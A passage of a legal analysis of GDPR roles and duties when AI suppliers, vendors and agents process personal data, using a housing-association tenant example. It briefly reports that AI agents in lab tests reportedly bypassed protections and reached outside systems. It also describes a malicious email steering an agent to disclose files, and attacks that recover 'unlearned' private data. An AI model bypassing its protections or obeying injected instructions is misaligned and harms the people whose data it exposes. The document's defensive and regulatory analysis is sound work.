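The order required the municipalities, not Google, to stop the disputed transfers or establish a legal basis for them, and to ensure that Google did not use the data for the prohibited purposes. The municipalities had until 1 March to explain their plans and until 1 August to comply. The decision did not ban Google's Chromebook laptops, but Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google* suggests that schools might have to stop using them if they could not restrict Google's processing. On 10 July, Datatilsynet confirmed that the municipalities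 were complying, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Danish Data Protection Agency's investigation into Google Workspace usage in schools*.

Iceland's data protection authority fined a customer, the municipality of Kópavogur, €19,907 over similar processing. According to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, the authority found that Google had processed pupils' data for its own purposes as well as on the municipality's instructions. The municipality could not show that this further use was compatible with educating the children.

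Under Datatilsynet's distinction between purposes, a school could send a pupil's essay to a hosted model's API for feedback, but would need a separate legal basis to let the provider use the essay to develop its next model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft address this problem by promising not to train on customers' data by default.

The same restriction could make faults harder to find. If the provider is barred from using customers' prompts to measure or improve performance, it may never learn that its model adds convictions to tenants' histories. The association could report the error without sending the original file, but the developer might be unable to reproduce it. A provider that needs real examples to correct a model may have to take on a controller's duties for that work, and its customers would need a lawful reason to supply them.

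### Callers and Google's contact-centre software

*Ambriz v. Google*, a case in federal court in northern California, concerned Google Cloud Contact Center AI, software that businesses use to handle customer calls. The software can talk to callers through a virtual agent or assist a human agent, for example by providing a transcript of what the caller told the virtual agent. According to Top Class Actions (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that Google had transcribed and analysed calls to companies such as Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot without disclosing its involvement.

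They sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretap law that prohibits intercepting a communication without authorisation and using what was learned. Plaintiffs can recover at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual loss, but the act exempts the parties to the conversation (Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza*, 2025). Google argued that it merely supplied the businesses with a tool. The court had to decide whether Google belonged to the business's side of the call or was a third party listening in.

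California's federal judges have taken two approaches to deciding whether a vendor is a third party. Under the "extension" approach, judges treat a vendor much like a tape recorder that the business has bought, unless the vendor uses the recording for its own ends. Under the "capability" approach, which the *Ambriz* court took from the 2023 case *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a vendor is a third party if its technology has the "capability to use the user data to its benefit", whether or not the vendor does so (Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims*, 2025).

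The court dismissed the first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but let the plaintiffs amend it. On 10 February 2025 it refused to dismiss the amended complaint (ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed*, 2025). It held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models. The court had to accept their allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that Google had broken the law and did not order it to change its product.

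The capability approach helps plaintiffs because a caller rarely knows what a vendor does with recordings before the vendor has to hand over evidence. But it can also cover vendors that have never used a recording for their own purposes, because almost any company that processes readable speech on its own servers could in principle train a model on that speech.

In August 2025 another judge of the same court, Susan Illston, applied the capability test rather than the extension test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. The plaintiff had phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's voice assistant had received her name, address and credit card details (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). In November a federal court in southern California refused to dismiss a similar claim against Invoca, whose software records calls to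 businesses. Holland & Knight (2026) still find no clear rule, because courts have ruled for both defendants and plaintiffs.

Defendants may also challenge the plaintiffs' right to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the mere ability to misuse data isn't such an injury. It relies on *Popa*, in which a federal appeals court found no concrete injury from routine tracking because it had not collected embarrassing or otherwise private information. That argument seems weaker when a vendor has received someone's address and card number. State courts do not apply the federal injury requirement, so a successful challenge might only move some of these cases to state court.

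### Capability, purpose and contract

Under the European test, a company does not acquire a purpose of its own merely because it could train on its customers' calls, if it has neither done so nor reserved the right to. *Russmedia* comes closest to the Californian approach because it emphasizes reserved rights. But a right reserved in a contract is still evidence of what a company intends to do, while technical ability alone is not.

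A hosted model company would find it hard to deny that it is able to train on customers' text, since it receives the text in readable form and trains models. A promise not to train on the text restricts the company but leaves it able to do so. A technical barrier might be a better defence under this test. For example, a developer that has published its weights never receives the calls that others process with them, and a provider cannot readily train on data if only the customer holds the encryption keys.

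California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, takes a third approach. It defines a "service provider" as a company that processes personal information for a business under a written contract that prohibits it from selling the information or using it for purposes outside the contract. This category resembles that of processor, but a vendor without a contract that meets the statute's requirements cannot be a service provider, even if it follows all of the business's instructions. Under the GDPR, a company that acts only on a controller's behalf is a processor even if the required contract is missing.

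The statute's regulations also let a service provider use personal information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, as long as it doesn't use the information to serve anyone else. The Danish authority treated some comparable improvements as serving Google's own purposes. A call-centre vendor could therefore be a service provider under one Californian law and an eavesdropper under another on the same call. In Europe, it could be a controller for part of the same work.

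The wiretap law lets people sue for damages, but it is poorly suited to errors in a model's output. It prohibits intercepting a conversation without permission, so even an accurate transcript may break the law if it was made secretly. A vendor that properly informs callers and obtains their consent can largely avoid liability under this law, possibly even if its model summarizes a call falsely.

### The facts that made a supplier a controller

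In the European cases, the supplier's use of data for its own purposes mattered most. This use made Microsoft a controller for its business statistics, and it meant that the Danish and Icelandic municipalities had to justify passing data to Google. Vague instructions also made Microsoft a controller. A supplier can fix vague instructions by rewriting its contract, but that won't be enough if it wants to keep using the data for itself.

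The Commission did not know all the types of data Microsoft processed, so it could not have determined them. However, the EDPS accepted that a processor may understand the technology better than its customer. These findings only partly support the ICO's argument for joint control. A customer is in a position like the Commission's if it doesn't know what happens to its prompts, but not if it merely cannot explain how the model's weights produce an answer.

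Duhs (2026), in *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*, sees a broader trend towards treating suppliers as controllers in order to protect individuals. She argues from *Google Spain* that a court may do so when a tool profoundly affects people's fundamental rights, and suggests that suppliers consider accepting joint control voluntarily. The trend is real, but the decisions about Microsoft and Google rest on the suppliers' processing of data for their own purposes or without adequate instructions. None of these decisions held a supplier to be a controller on the ground that its software had produced a false or harmful statement about someone.

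## Fine-tuning, retrieval and agents

Many organisations adapt a foundation model to their own work instead of buying a largely finished product like those Microsoft and Google were selling. They may train the model further on their records, connect it to their documents or let it carry out tasks as an agent. Each adaptation adds operations on personal data, and the company that decides how those operations work may not be the one that trained the model. Adaptation can therefore change who the controller is. It can also let a customer or vendor correct errors that they could previously only report.

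### Four ways to supply an AI application

*Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (10 June 2026), a report from the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), covers the GDPR roles of a supplier that builds on other companies' models. It came out of a three-month pilot in which IMY's experts advised Eggsplain, a Swedish technology company that supplies servers and an app store from which its customers install AI applications. Eggsplain does not train models from scratch, but it may fine-tune an existing model before a customer receives it. The report is guidance, and IMY warns that its assessments could change with new legislation, judgments or EDPB guidelines.

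A supplier that passes on another company's application without changing the model normally has no role under the GDPR in the customer's use of it, provided that the supplier handles no personal data during that use and decides neither the purposes nor the essential means of the processing. The supplier is still a controller for the account, licence and billing details it keeps about the customer's staff.

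The supplier is normally a controller if it fine-tunes a model with personal data on its own initiative, in order to offer the result to a wider group of customers. It decides that the model needs further training, which data to use, how to adapt the model and that the result will be part of its product. No customer has ordered the work or has a say in it. (The AI Act has its own thresholds for companies that modify models.)

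When one customer commissions the fine-tuning, that customer is normally the controller and the supplier is its processor. In IMY's example, the customer sets the purpose, selects or provides the training data, says what the supplier should optimise the model for and sets limits for training and testing. The supplier can still choose its tools, its working method and some technical settings.

A supplier and a customer that develop an application together are joint controllers if both influence the purpose and essential means of the processing, for example by deciding together which categories of personal data to use, how to test the model and what to do with the result. Cooperation or a shared commercial interest alone does not make them joint controllers. If a supplier fine-tunes a model for one customer as a processor and later agrees with that customer to develop the result further, IMY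 would assess the further development separately, and the supplier would remain a processor for the earlier work.

IMY normally regards the customer as the controller for later use of the model, regardless of who fine-tuned it. The customer decides what to use the application for, which data sources to connect and what to do with the answers. A supplier that runs or maintains the servers may be a processor for that use. The housing association would therefore normally be the controller for the summary containing the false conviction, even if a supplier's careless fine-tuning had made the model more likely to generate false information of that kind.

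IMY distinguishes these duties from the supplier's contractual obligations. If a product lacks a function the supplier promised, the customer may be able to demand a repair or damages, and the GDPR does not usually govern that dispute. The association's purchase contract might therefore be a better way to get a faulty model fixed than its data-processing agreement, but the tenant is not a party to either.

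The Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch finds no surprises in the report but questions whether such precise distinctions are feasible in practice. The doubt is reasonable because a supplier might fine-tune a model for the whole housing sector and then again for one landlord, with both rounds shaping the same set of weights. The supplier's records could show who decided what in each round, but they might not show which round caused a particular false sentence.

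### Where the UK regulator would disagree

The ICO's Core-2 example, in which company A fine-tunes its model on customer data from company B, also covers the steps before hosting. The ICO assesses sending the data and training the model separately. B is the controller when it sends the data, and A is most likely its processor, provided A acts on B's behalf and B can verify that A offers sufficient guarantees.

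The ICO gives the same two outcomes for the training as for hosting. A is B's processor if B has "meaningful influence and control" over the main decisions during fine-tuning. Otherwise, A and B may be joint controllers.

Suppose the housing association commissions a developer to fine-tune a model. The association asks for better summaries for home visits, chooses 3,000 tenancy files and requires the results to match its officers' summaries. It knows nothing about the original training data and leaves the training settings to the developer. Under IMY's criteria, the association is the controller and the developer its processor, because the association decided why to do the work and which tenants' data to use. Under the ICO's approach, they could well be joint controllers, because the association had little influence over how the model would learn from the files.

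The disagreement is partly about how much those settings, known as hyperparameters, matter. They include how many times the software goes through the examples and how strongly each example changes the weights. More passes may bring the summaries closer to the officers' style, but they can also make the model more likely to memorise a tenant's details. IMY treats some technical settings as practical matters for a processor, but does not say which ones. The ICO includes hyperparameters among the developer's decisions that shape a model's behaviour. A setting that affects whether a tenant's medical history stays in the weights is arguably more than a practical matter.

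The regulators also disagree about what follows when a customer has little influence over training. IMY considers a supplier a joint controller only if it actually takes part in deciding the purposes and essential means. The ICO, in its general case for joint control, treats the customer's lack of influence as a sign that the supplier may share responsibility. IMY's approach is closer to the EDPB's guidelines, because a customer's inability to influence the training does not give the supplier a purpose of its own. But the ICO's approach is more likely to place some of the duty on the company that can change how the model learns. A supplier doing the same work in both countries might need a processor contract in Sweden and a joint-controller arrangement in the UK.

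### Using customers' data to improve a general model

The two regulators agree that a supplier acts as a controller when it reuses one customer's data to improve a model for everyone. In the ICO's example, company A wants to train the general model, Core, on what people have typed into B's version. If A was B's processor for the fine-tuning, it cannot decide to do this alone, because the new training falls outside B's instructions. B would have to agree to transfer the data, and each company would act as a separate controller. If A and B were joint controllers for the fine-tuning, A is still a separate controller for the later training, and the companies need a data-sharing arrangement.

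IMY gives a parallel example from customer support. A supplier analyses old support cases to improve its own helpdesk. The cases include names and contact details that customers provided to get particular problems solved. The supplier is normally a controller for the analysis because it decides to do it and chooses which cases to include and how to study them.

The same reasoning applies to tenancy files. When the supplier produces a summary for a home visit, it does what the association asked. But a better general model trained on those files is the supplier's own product, which it can sell to other landlords. The supplier also decides which files to train on, how long to keep them and who can use the model.

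As a controller, the supplier needs its own legal basis, and the association needs a lawful reason to share information it collected to manage its tenants' homes. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), a commentary by the Swedish law firm Fylgia, warns that a standard agreement calling the supplier a processor for everything may not be enough. It advises customers to look closely at any clause that lets a supplier train or improve its own models.

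A supplier can also reuse personal data through a model's weights, even if it keeps none of the original files. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model as the association's processor, then sells the same model to another landlord. IMY notes that a fine-tuned model can generate information connected with its training material. If the weights contain tenants' personal data, the vendor is using that data for its own purposes when it sells the model, and is a controller for that use. The vendor could avoid this by keeping separate weights for each customer.

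### Fine-tuning on the tenancy files

Suppose the association now asks its vendor to improve the assistant's summaries. The developer offers fine-tuning as a service, which creates a separate version of the model and leaves the original unchanged. The vendor prepares training examples, each pairing extracts from a tenancy file with a summary that a housing officer has written and checked.

The association is the controller for choosing the files and turning them into examples. The vendor does that work as its processor, and the developer runs the training as a sub-processor. The ICO might consider the association and one or both suppliers joint controllers for the training if the association could not meaningfully influence it. The developer remains the controller for the original training of the foundation model. If the vendor had instead collected files from several landlords to build a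 housing model for the whole market, it would be a controller for that project.

The vendor can fine-tune the model to change its behaviour, as well as filter its answers. To do this, it can add training examples in which neither the file nor the correct summary mentions a conviction, then test the new version on files left out of training. This might make invented convictions less common, but could not guarantee that the model would never produce another.

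The vendor can also remove one tenant's data from a fine-tuned model more easily than the developer could remove it from the original model. IMY notes that fine-tuning is much faster than training from scratch, because the model reuses patterns it has already learned. So the vendor could delete the tenant's file from the examples, discard the fine-tuned version and have the developer fine-tune the original model again. But fine-tuning creates a risk that the model will put one tenant's details into another tenant's summary.

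### Retrieving documents instead

The vendor could give the model better information without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The assistant already does something similar when it sends extracts from one tenant's file. Suppose the vendor connects it to a store of all the association's files, emails, complaints and scanned letters. The software divides these documents into passages and indexes them. When an officer asks about the tenant, the software selects the passages that best match the question.

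The association is the controller for the document store, the searches and the resulting answers. According to IMY, choosing which data sources to connect is one of the decisions that make a customer the controller. The vendor is a processor if it hosts the index and runs the searches, and the developer is a sub-processor for the passages it receives.

That changes if the vendor adds a source it chose itself, such as a database of local newspaper reports about court cases. The ICO treats choosing data sources as one of the overarching decisions that make an organisation a controller. Unless the association made an informed decision to include the newspaper reports, the vendor would probably be a controller or joint controller for searching them. Vague instructions from the association would not protect the vendor. In another of the ICO's examples, a consultancy that analyses an application's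 queries may become a joint controller if its client's instructions are so general that it relies largely on its own judgement.

Who can correct the false conviction depends on what caused it and how the vendor adapted the model:

| Cause | After fine-tuning | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| A record wrongly gives the tenant a conviction | The association corrects the record, but the suppliers must repeat the fine-tuning to change the weights | The association corrects the record, and the vendor updates the index |
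| The system confuses two tenants | The vendor corrects the examples and has the developer repeat the fine-tuning | The vendor changes the search, for example to match tenancy numbers instead of names |
| The model invents a conviction with no source | The vendor adds examples that discourage such inventions, or the developer changes the original model | The vendor blocks claims that have no supporting passage, but only the developer can change the weights |

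Retrieval gives the association more control over errors in its own records, because a corrected document can affect the next answer. It also makes errors easier to diagnose if the vendor keeps a record of the passages it sent, because the association can then see whether the conviction came from a document or from the model. Fine-tuning leaves no similar record linking a sentence in the summary to a training example.

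But a correct document does not guarantee a correct answer. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, accepts that retrieval and fine-tuning can improve accuracy but warns that models can still invent or misinterpret facts. Searching the whole store may also expose more personal data, for example if a neighbour's complaint matches a question about the tenant.

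### When software chooses the recipient

With retrieval, someone connects each data source in advance, whereas an agent may choose its sources and the companies it sends data to while it works. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Software gives the model access to tools such as email or another company's translation service. The model selects a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished.

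Suppose the housing officer asks an agent to prepare the whole home visit. The agent reads the tenant's file, looks up bus times, sends one of the tenant's letters to a translation service and emails a repair contractor. Under the EDPB's guidelines, only a controller may decide who can see the data. But nobody at the association chose the translation service. The vendor connected the agent to the web, and the model found the service there.

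The AEPD gives the most specific answer about roles. It treats an agent as a means of processing, not a party with legal responsibility, so the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes remains the controller. To determine an outside company's role, the AEPD first asks what that role would be if the organisation did the same work without an agent, then considers any extra processing the agent introduces.

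| What the agent does | Outside company's usual role |
|---|---|
| Looks up non-personal information, such as opening hours, without the service being able to identify a user | None |
| Sends non-personal text to a service that links it to a user in order to remember the context | Processor |
| Sends personal data to a service that performs part of the task | Processor |
| Obtains personal data from a public authority's register | Separate controller |
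| Sends a patient's treatment costs to the patient's insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's service | That company is a processor |

Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* distinguishes execution from responsibility. The agent may carry out the operations, but the law attributes them to the organisation that deploys it and determines their purposes and essential means.

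The comparison works well when an agent contacts companies the association already uses, but less well when it finds a new one. An employee who wanted to send tenants' letters to a new translation firm would first need a data-processing contract, whereas an agent could send them within seconds. If the vendor uses the firm as a sub-processor, the vendor must also give the association advance notice.

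The AEPD therefore expects the controller to document the data flows, including every third party and its role. It also suggests restricting agents to an approved list of services. The association then decides in advance who may receive the data, and the agent only chooses among those services. The AEPD warns against letting agents give consent or accept contracts without some control, because this could bind the user to a new controller unintentionally.

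If an agent goes beyond what the association expected, the association would probably still be a controller for the disclosure. The Court of Justice held in the Lithuanian app case that a controller need not have agreed to the specific operations. The translation firm could be a processor if it only translated the letter, though the lack of a contract would breach the GDPR. It would be a controller if it kept the letter to train its own model. The vendor might share responsibility for the disclosure if it had selected the firm for its own commercial benefit. The developer is less closely connected to the choice of recipient, even though the way it trained the model influenced which step the model selected.

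### The French and UK positions on agents

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* is a July 2026 note by CIANum, France's council on AI and digital technology, published by the CNIL. It finds that agents make it harder to identify each party's responsibilities and to distinguish controllers from processors, because they combine several models and outside services and make some decisions themselves. The agent often initiates a call to an outside service that the user's request never mentioned. The note states that someone must still be identifiable as the controller and able to ensure compliance, but it does not assign roles to particular recipients.

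The note also says that AI systems have no legal personality but are not merely passive tools. The AEPD is more willing to treat an agent like any other technical means. This difference may matter little for the association, since both positions require a human organisation to be responsible. It could matter more for suppliers, because the French note leaves room to argue about how to divide responsibility among them. The note suggests that the EDPB issue recommendations for developers and deployers of agents.

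The ICO likewise holds that an organisation remains responsible when it uses an agent. It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control increasingly autonomous systems, but they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO considers it essential to identify one or more controllers, and says that suppliers should make sure their systems suit their customers and the tasks involved. The January report does not go through outside services one by one as the AEPD does. In its press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*, the ICO says that roles may be harder to determine when several companies provide different parts of a system.

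On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents. The 37-page document covers six themes, including accountability, transparency and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In it, the ICO explains how it currently interprets the law and asks how organisations deal with questions such as who counts as a controller. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

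Some of its requests concern evidence that could later help establish responsibility. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, they cover tamper-evident logs, a six-part identifier for each agent and the separation of sessions. For the home visit, such records might show which agent sent the tenant's letter, on whose behalf and to whom. They would not by themselves show who had determined the purpose.

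Also on 8 October, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the regulator had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO had not found that any of these organisations broke the law. An organisation that runs its own agent in a test is not acting on a customer's instructions, so it is likely to be the controller for any personal data the agent collects.

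### Memory and the spread of an error

An agent can repeat a mistake long after it finishes the task. CIANum distinguishes an agent's context, which the system deletes when a task ends, from its memory, which the system keeps for later tasks. If the false conviction enters the memory, the agent might use it when preparing the next visit, or tell the repair contractor that the tenant has a criminal record and that two people should go.

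The ICO expects inaccurate information in an agent's memory to affect many later decisions. The remedy may range from a simple reset to a more fundamental change to the model. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent uses incorrect information to judge a prospective tenant's reliability. If the agent has drawn on many datasets and made its own inferences from them, the company may struggle to find the original error or correct everything that followed from it.

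In the association's case, the vendor would have to provide a way to find and delete entries in the agent's memory. The AEPD expects systems to allow this by design, because both memories and logs may contain personal data. The association could then remove the conviction, but the agent might invent it again unless the developer or vendor changed the model. The French note recommends giving each agent a separate memory, which would limit how far the error could spread.

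The association can also limit what the agent can do. As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD recommends the Rule of 2, under which an agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive information and take automatic action. The home-visit agent could do all three if it read incoming emails, opened tenancy files and sent messages. A malicious email might then cause it to disclose a file. Requiring the officer to approve each outgoing message would prevent some disclosures, and might stop the conviction from reaching the contractor if she noticed that it was false.

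Deleting the conviction from memory does not remove the copy that the agent has already sent to another company. CIANum points out that people may not know which agent collected their data, where the system kept it or which controller to contact. It recommends keeping a record of each task that lists the data, agents and outside services involved, with their exchanges in order. The association could use that record to trace the conviction to the contractor, but the contractor would still have to correct its own files.

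## Which duties reach a model's behaviour, and who can meet them

Correcting the files and clearing the agent's memory does not change the model, so it may invent a conviction for the next tenant. Several GDPR duties apply when an organisation uses a model on information about people, although no article deals with model behaviour as such. Most of these duties bind only controllers.

### Duties by role

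Two principles in Article 5 come closest to regulating a model's output. Processing must be fair, and personal data must be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. How accurate the data must be depends on the purpose of the processing. Comic verse about a named politician may need little accuracy, but a summary that an officer reads before visiting a tenant needs much more.

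| Duty | What it could require of a model in use | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (Article 5) | Answers and scores that don't unjustifiably disadvantage people | Bound | Not directly bound |
| Accuracy (Article 5) | Reasonable steps to prevent and correct false statements | Bound | Not directly bound |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of a false statement at the person's request | Bound | Assists under its contract |
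| Erasure (Article 17) | Removal of personal data, including from the weights if they contain it | Bound | Assists under its contract |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, unless the controller has compelling grounds | Bound | Assists under its contract |
| Protection by design (Article 25) | Safeguards built in before and during use | Bound | Not directly bound |
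| Security (Article 32) | Protection against leaks, unauthorised access and accidental alteration | Bound | Bound |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | A study of high risks before use begins | Bound | Assists under its contract |

Processors have other duties of their own, such as reporting a data breach to the controller, but none directly requires a processor's model to be accurate or fair.

The rights in Articles 16 and 17 apply to data that exists. The tenant can have the false sentence removed from her file, but it is less clear that she can demand a model that will not produce it again. A memorised address may already be personal data inside the weights, but an invented conviction may not exist until the model generates it, so there is nothing to rectify beforehand. The duties of accuracy and data protection by design are more useful here because they require a controller to take precautions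 before the next answer.

A regulator would probably apply Article 32's security duty only to leaks, intrusions and corrupted records. The article might also offer a way to hold a processor responsible for a model's errors, because it lists "accidental" alteration of personal data as a risk, and a summary that adds a conviction that is not in the file arguably alters the data. But the model has written new text and left the original file intact. Reading the duty this broadly would also make processors answerable for accuracy, which Article 5 leaves to controllers.

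### The producer gap

Article 25 requires the controller to choose safeguards both when it decides how to process data and while it processes them. The association must therefore think about invented facts before it buys the assistant. The company that designed the model has the same duty under the article only if it is itself a controller. Recital 78 only encourages producers to consider data protection, and a recital creates no duty of its own.

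Since 2019, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, which meet as the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), have proposed closing this gap. The DSK argues in *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) that Article 25's principles are really addressed to manufacturers, importers and suppliers but bind only the users of their products, so users with no influence over the design carry the liability risk alone. This slightly overstates the gap for AI, because a developer is a controller, and so bound by Article 25, when it trains on personal data or runs its own chatbot. The description does fit a developer that acts as the association's processor, or one that publishes weights and never receives a tenancy file.

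The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (March 2026) gives more detail. Manufacturers and suppliers would have to comply with all the principles in Article 5(1), including accuracy and fairness. They would issue declarations of conformity and supply standardised information that customers could adapt for their own impact assessments. The rules on privacy-friendly default settings would also apply to processors. A later paper from the authorities, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, again lists duties for manufacturers among its main points.

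The December resolution argued that manufacturers would face no significant extra burden because the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, already imposes most of the duties. That is plausible for security but not for accuracy. A manufacturer can test encryption without knowing who will buy the product, whereas a summary's accuracy depends on the file and on what the reader needs from it. A workable duty on developers would probably have to cover something they can measure in advance, such as how often a model's summaries include facts that are not in the document.

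### The available controls

A party with a duty needs some means of changing the result. The main options differ in how many people a repair reaches.

| Control | Who can normally use it | What the change reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Models trained afterwards | No effect on finished weights |
| Retraining | Developer | Everyone who uses the new version | Cost and time |
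| Post-training, including unlearning | Developer; others for their own fine-tuned version | Everyone who uses that version | May hide data without removing it, or damage other abilities |
| Output filter | API provider, vendor, sometimes deployer | Answers that pass through the filter | Misses some errors and blocks some true statements |
| Standing instructions | Vendor | That vendor's product | The model may not follow them |
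| Retrieval sources | Vendor and deployer | Answers that draw on those documents | The model can still add or misread facts |
| Human review | Deployer | Answers a person checks before use | The reviewer may not notice the error |
| Stopping use | Deployer | That deployer's operations | Other organisations still use the model |

Post-training is any further training after the first, broad run. It includes teaching a model to follow instructions or decline requests.

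People are easiest to protect before training starts. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training text with fake ones, which may do little harm to a model meant to learn language rather than facts about individuals. It also suggests leaving a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. For a finished model, it mentions a channel for people to report that the model has reproduced their data and explain how they got it to do so. The developer can then repeat the prompt and assess whether a removal technique works.

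The EDPB presents these steps mainly as extra safeguards for a controller that relies on legitimate interests. A developer might need them to justify its training, but the association cannot demand them just because the EDPB has listed them.

Output filters are attractive because a company can install one in an afternoon, but they can only block problems they detect in the text. In 2023, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues published an experiment with a filter that blocked every exact copy of a training passage. Slight changes to the style of the prompt still extracted the same information in a different form.

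An invented conviction is even harder to filter, because nobody has a list of inventions to block. Suppose the association's assistant writes 10,000 summaries a year, of which 300 correctly mention a conviction in the file and 20 invent one. A filter that removes every mention of a conviction would catch all 20 inventions, but it would also remove the 300 true statements, so about 94% of what it blocked would be correct. An officer may need some of those true statements for her own safety. Software that compares each mention with the file would do better, but only the vendor or another company with access to the file can run it.

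### Experiments on making a model forget

The most reliable way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain it without that data. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) estimates that retraining a large language model could cost millions of dollars in computation and take weeks. Few developers would do that to remove one address. They would more likely try machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

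Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to be forgotten, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Used alone, this method can damage the model's other abilities, so researchers usually add a penalty for changing the model's answers to other questions. The strength of the penalty sets the balance between forgetting and general ability.

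In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether five such methods remove private details or only hide them. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model on 6,400 questions and answers about these profiles until it had memorised them, then applied each method to a selected part of the data.

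After one version of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about the selected postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes from the model's output probabilities, by choosing the letter or digit it rated least likely at each position. Guessing cannot explain this result, because a postcode of three letters and three digits has about 17.6 million possible values. The method worked because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, and anyone who knew this could recover the postcodes the same way.

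The test favoured the attacker, who had the unlearned model and knew how the researchers had altered it. A housing officer who sees only finished text could not repeat it. The model had also been trained on each fact in four differently worded questions, which is more exposure than a single forum post would give it to an address. Even so, someone who downloads open weights is in a similar position to the attacker, and the result undermines any claim that the data has gone. The researchers add that methods that change only the prompt or how the model selects words leave the original weights intact.

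*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on real personal details from about 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron. It used three attacks to recover the details: asking the model for them directly, putting examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model. The researchers often gave the unlearning methods only 20% or 50% of the private records, because a developer cannot find every personal detail in a web-scale dataset.

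Most methods mainly changed the model's final layers, the last stages of its calculation, and left much of the information in earlier ones, so fine-tuning could restore it. The researchers' own improvements only partly worked. After one that intervened in several layers, fine-tuning still recovered 30.39% of the private details. A vendor with access to a developer's fine-tuning service might therefore restore, perhaps by accident, data that the developer believed it had removed.

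Forgetting one record also affected other people's data. How far the effect spread between two records correlated strongly (0.73) with whether they had pushed the weights in similar directions during training, but hardly at all (−0.04) with who had emailed whom. A developer that removes the tenant's address therefore cannot predict whose details will change by looking at her family or neighbours. The more resistant methods also tended to reduce the model's general ability more, although the multi-layer method preserved more of it than an established method that works on the model's internal representations.

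A developer would have to repeat this work as requests arrived. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, lists successive requests, side effects and verification among the open challenges. None of these experiments addresses the tenant's invented conviction, because there is no training example of it for the model to forget. To reduce such inventions, a developer has to change how the model behaves when it lacks information, which affects answers about everyone.

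### When removal is impractical

The law already makes some allowance for these difficulties. Article 25 refers to the state of the art and the cost of implementation. The EDPB lists technical and financial feasibility among the factors a regulator may consider when choosing a corrective measure, along with the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach and the amount of data. A regulator would find it hard to defend an order to retrain a model because of one harmless birthday, but might be able to defend one that concerned thousands of home addresses.

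EU legislators have considered writing a similar compromise into the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) reproduces a draft on sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally. The controller would have to remove any such data it found. If removal meant re-engineering the model, the controller could instead effectively protect the data from use in outputs and disclosure to others. Germany reserved its position on that passage in March, and the wording is not yet final.

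Under that draft, a good output filter could lawfully substitute for removing a memorised diagnosis. This makes sense for a hosted model, where the provider controls all access, but much less for published weights, which anyone can run without the filter. The draft exception covers only the special categories in Article 9, so it would not apply to a criminal conviction.

The DSK accepts substitutes in principle but wants stricter terms for them. It asks legislators to favour AI systems that let people exercise their rights, and to require equivalent or compensating protection where fulfilling a right is technically impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

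### Four faults compared

The table covers the case where the association uses a vendor's product built on a model that the developer hosts itself. "Joint" means that the association and the developer are joint controllers for producing the answer. The vendor remains a processor.

| Fault | Main duties | Duty-holder if the association is sole controller | Duty-holder if control is joint | Who can repair it |
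|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reveals a memorised address | Erasure, objection, protection by design | Association for the answer; developer for its own training and any personal data left in its weights | Both for the answer; developer alone for the training | Developer can change the weights; developer or vendor can filter |
| The model invents a conviction | Accuracy, rectification, protection by design | Association | Both for the summary; association alone for its file | Association can correct the file; vendor can check answers against it; developer can change the weights |
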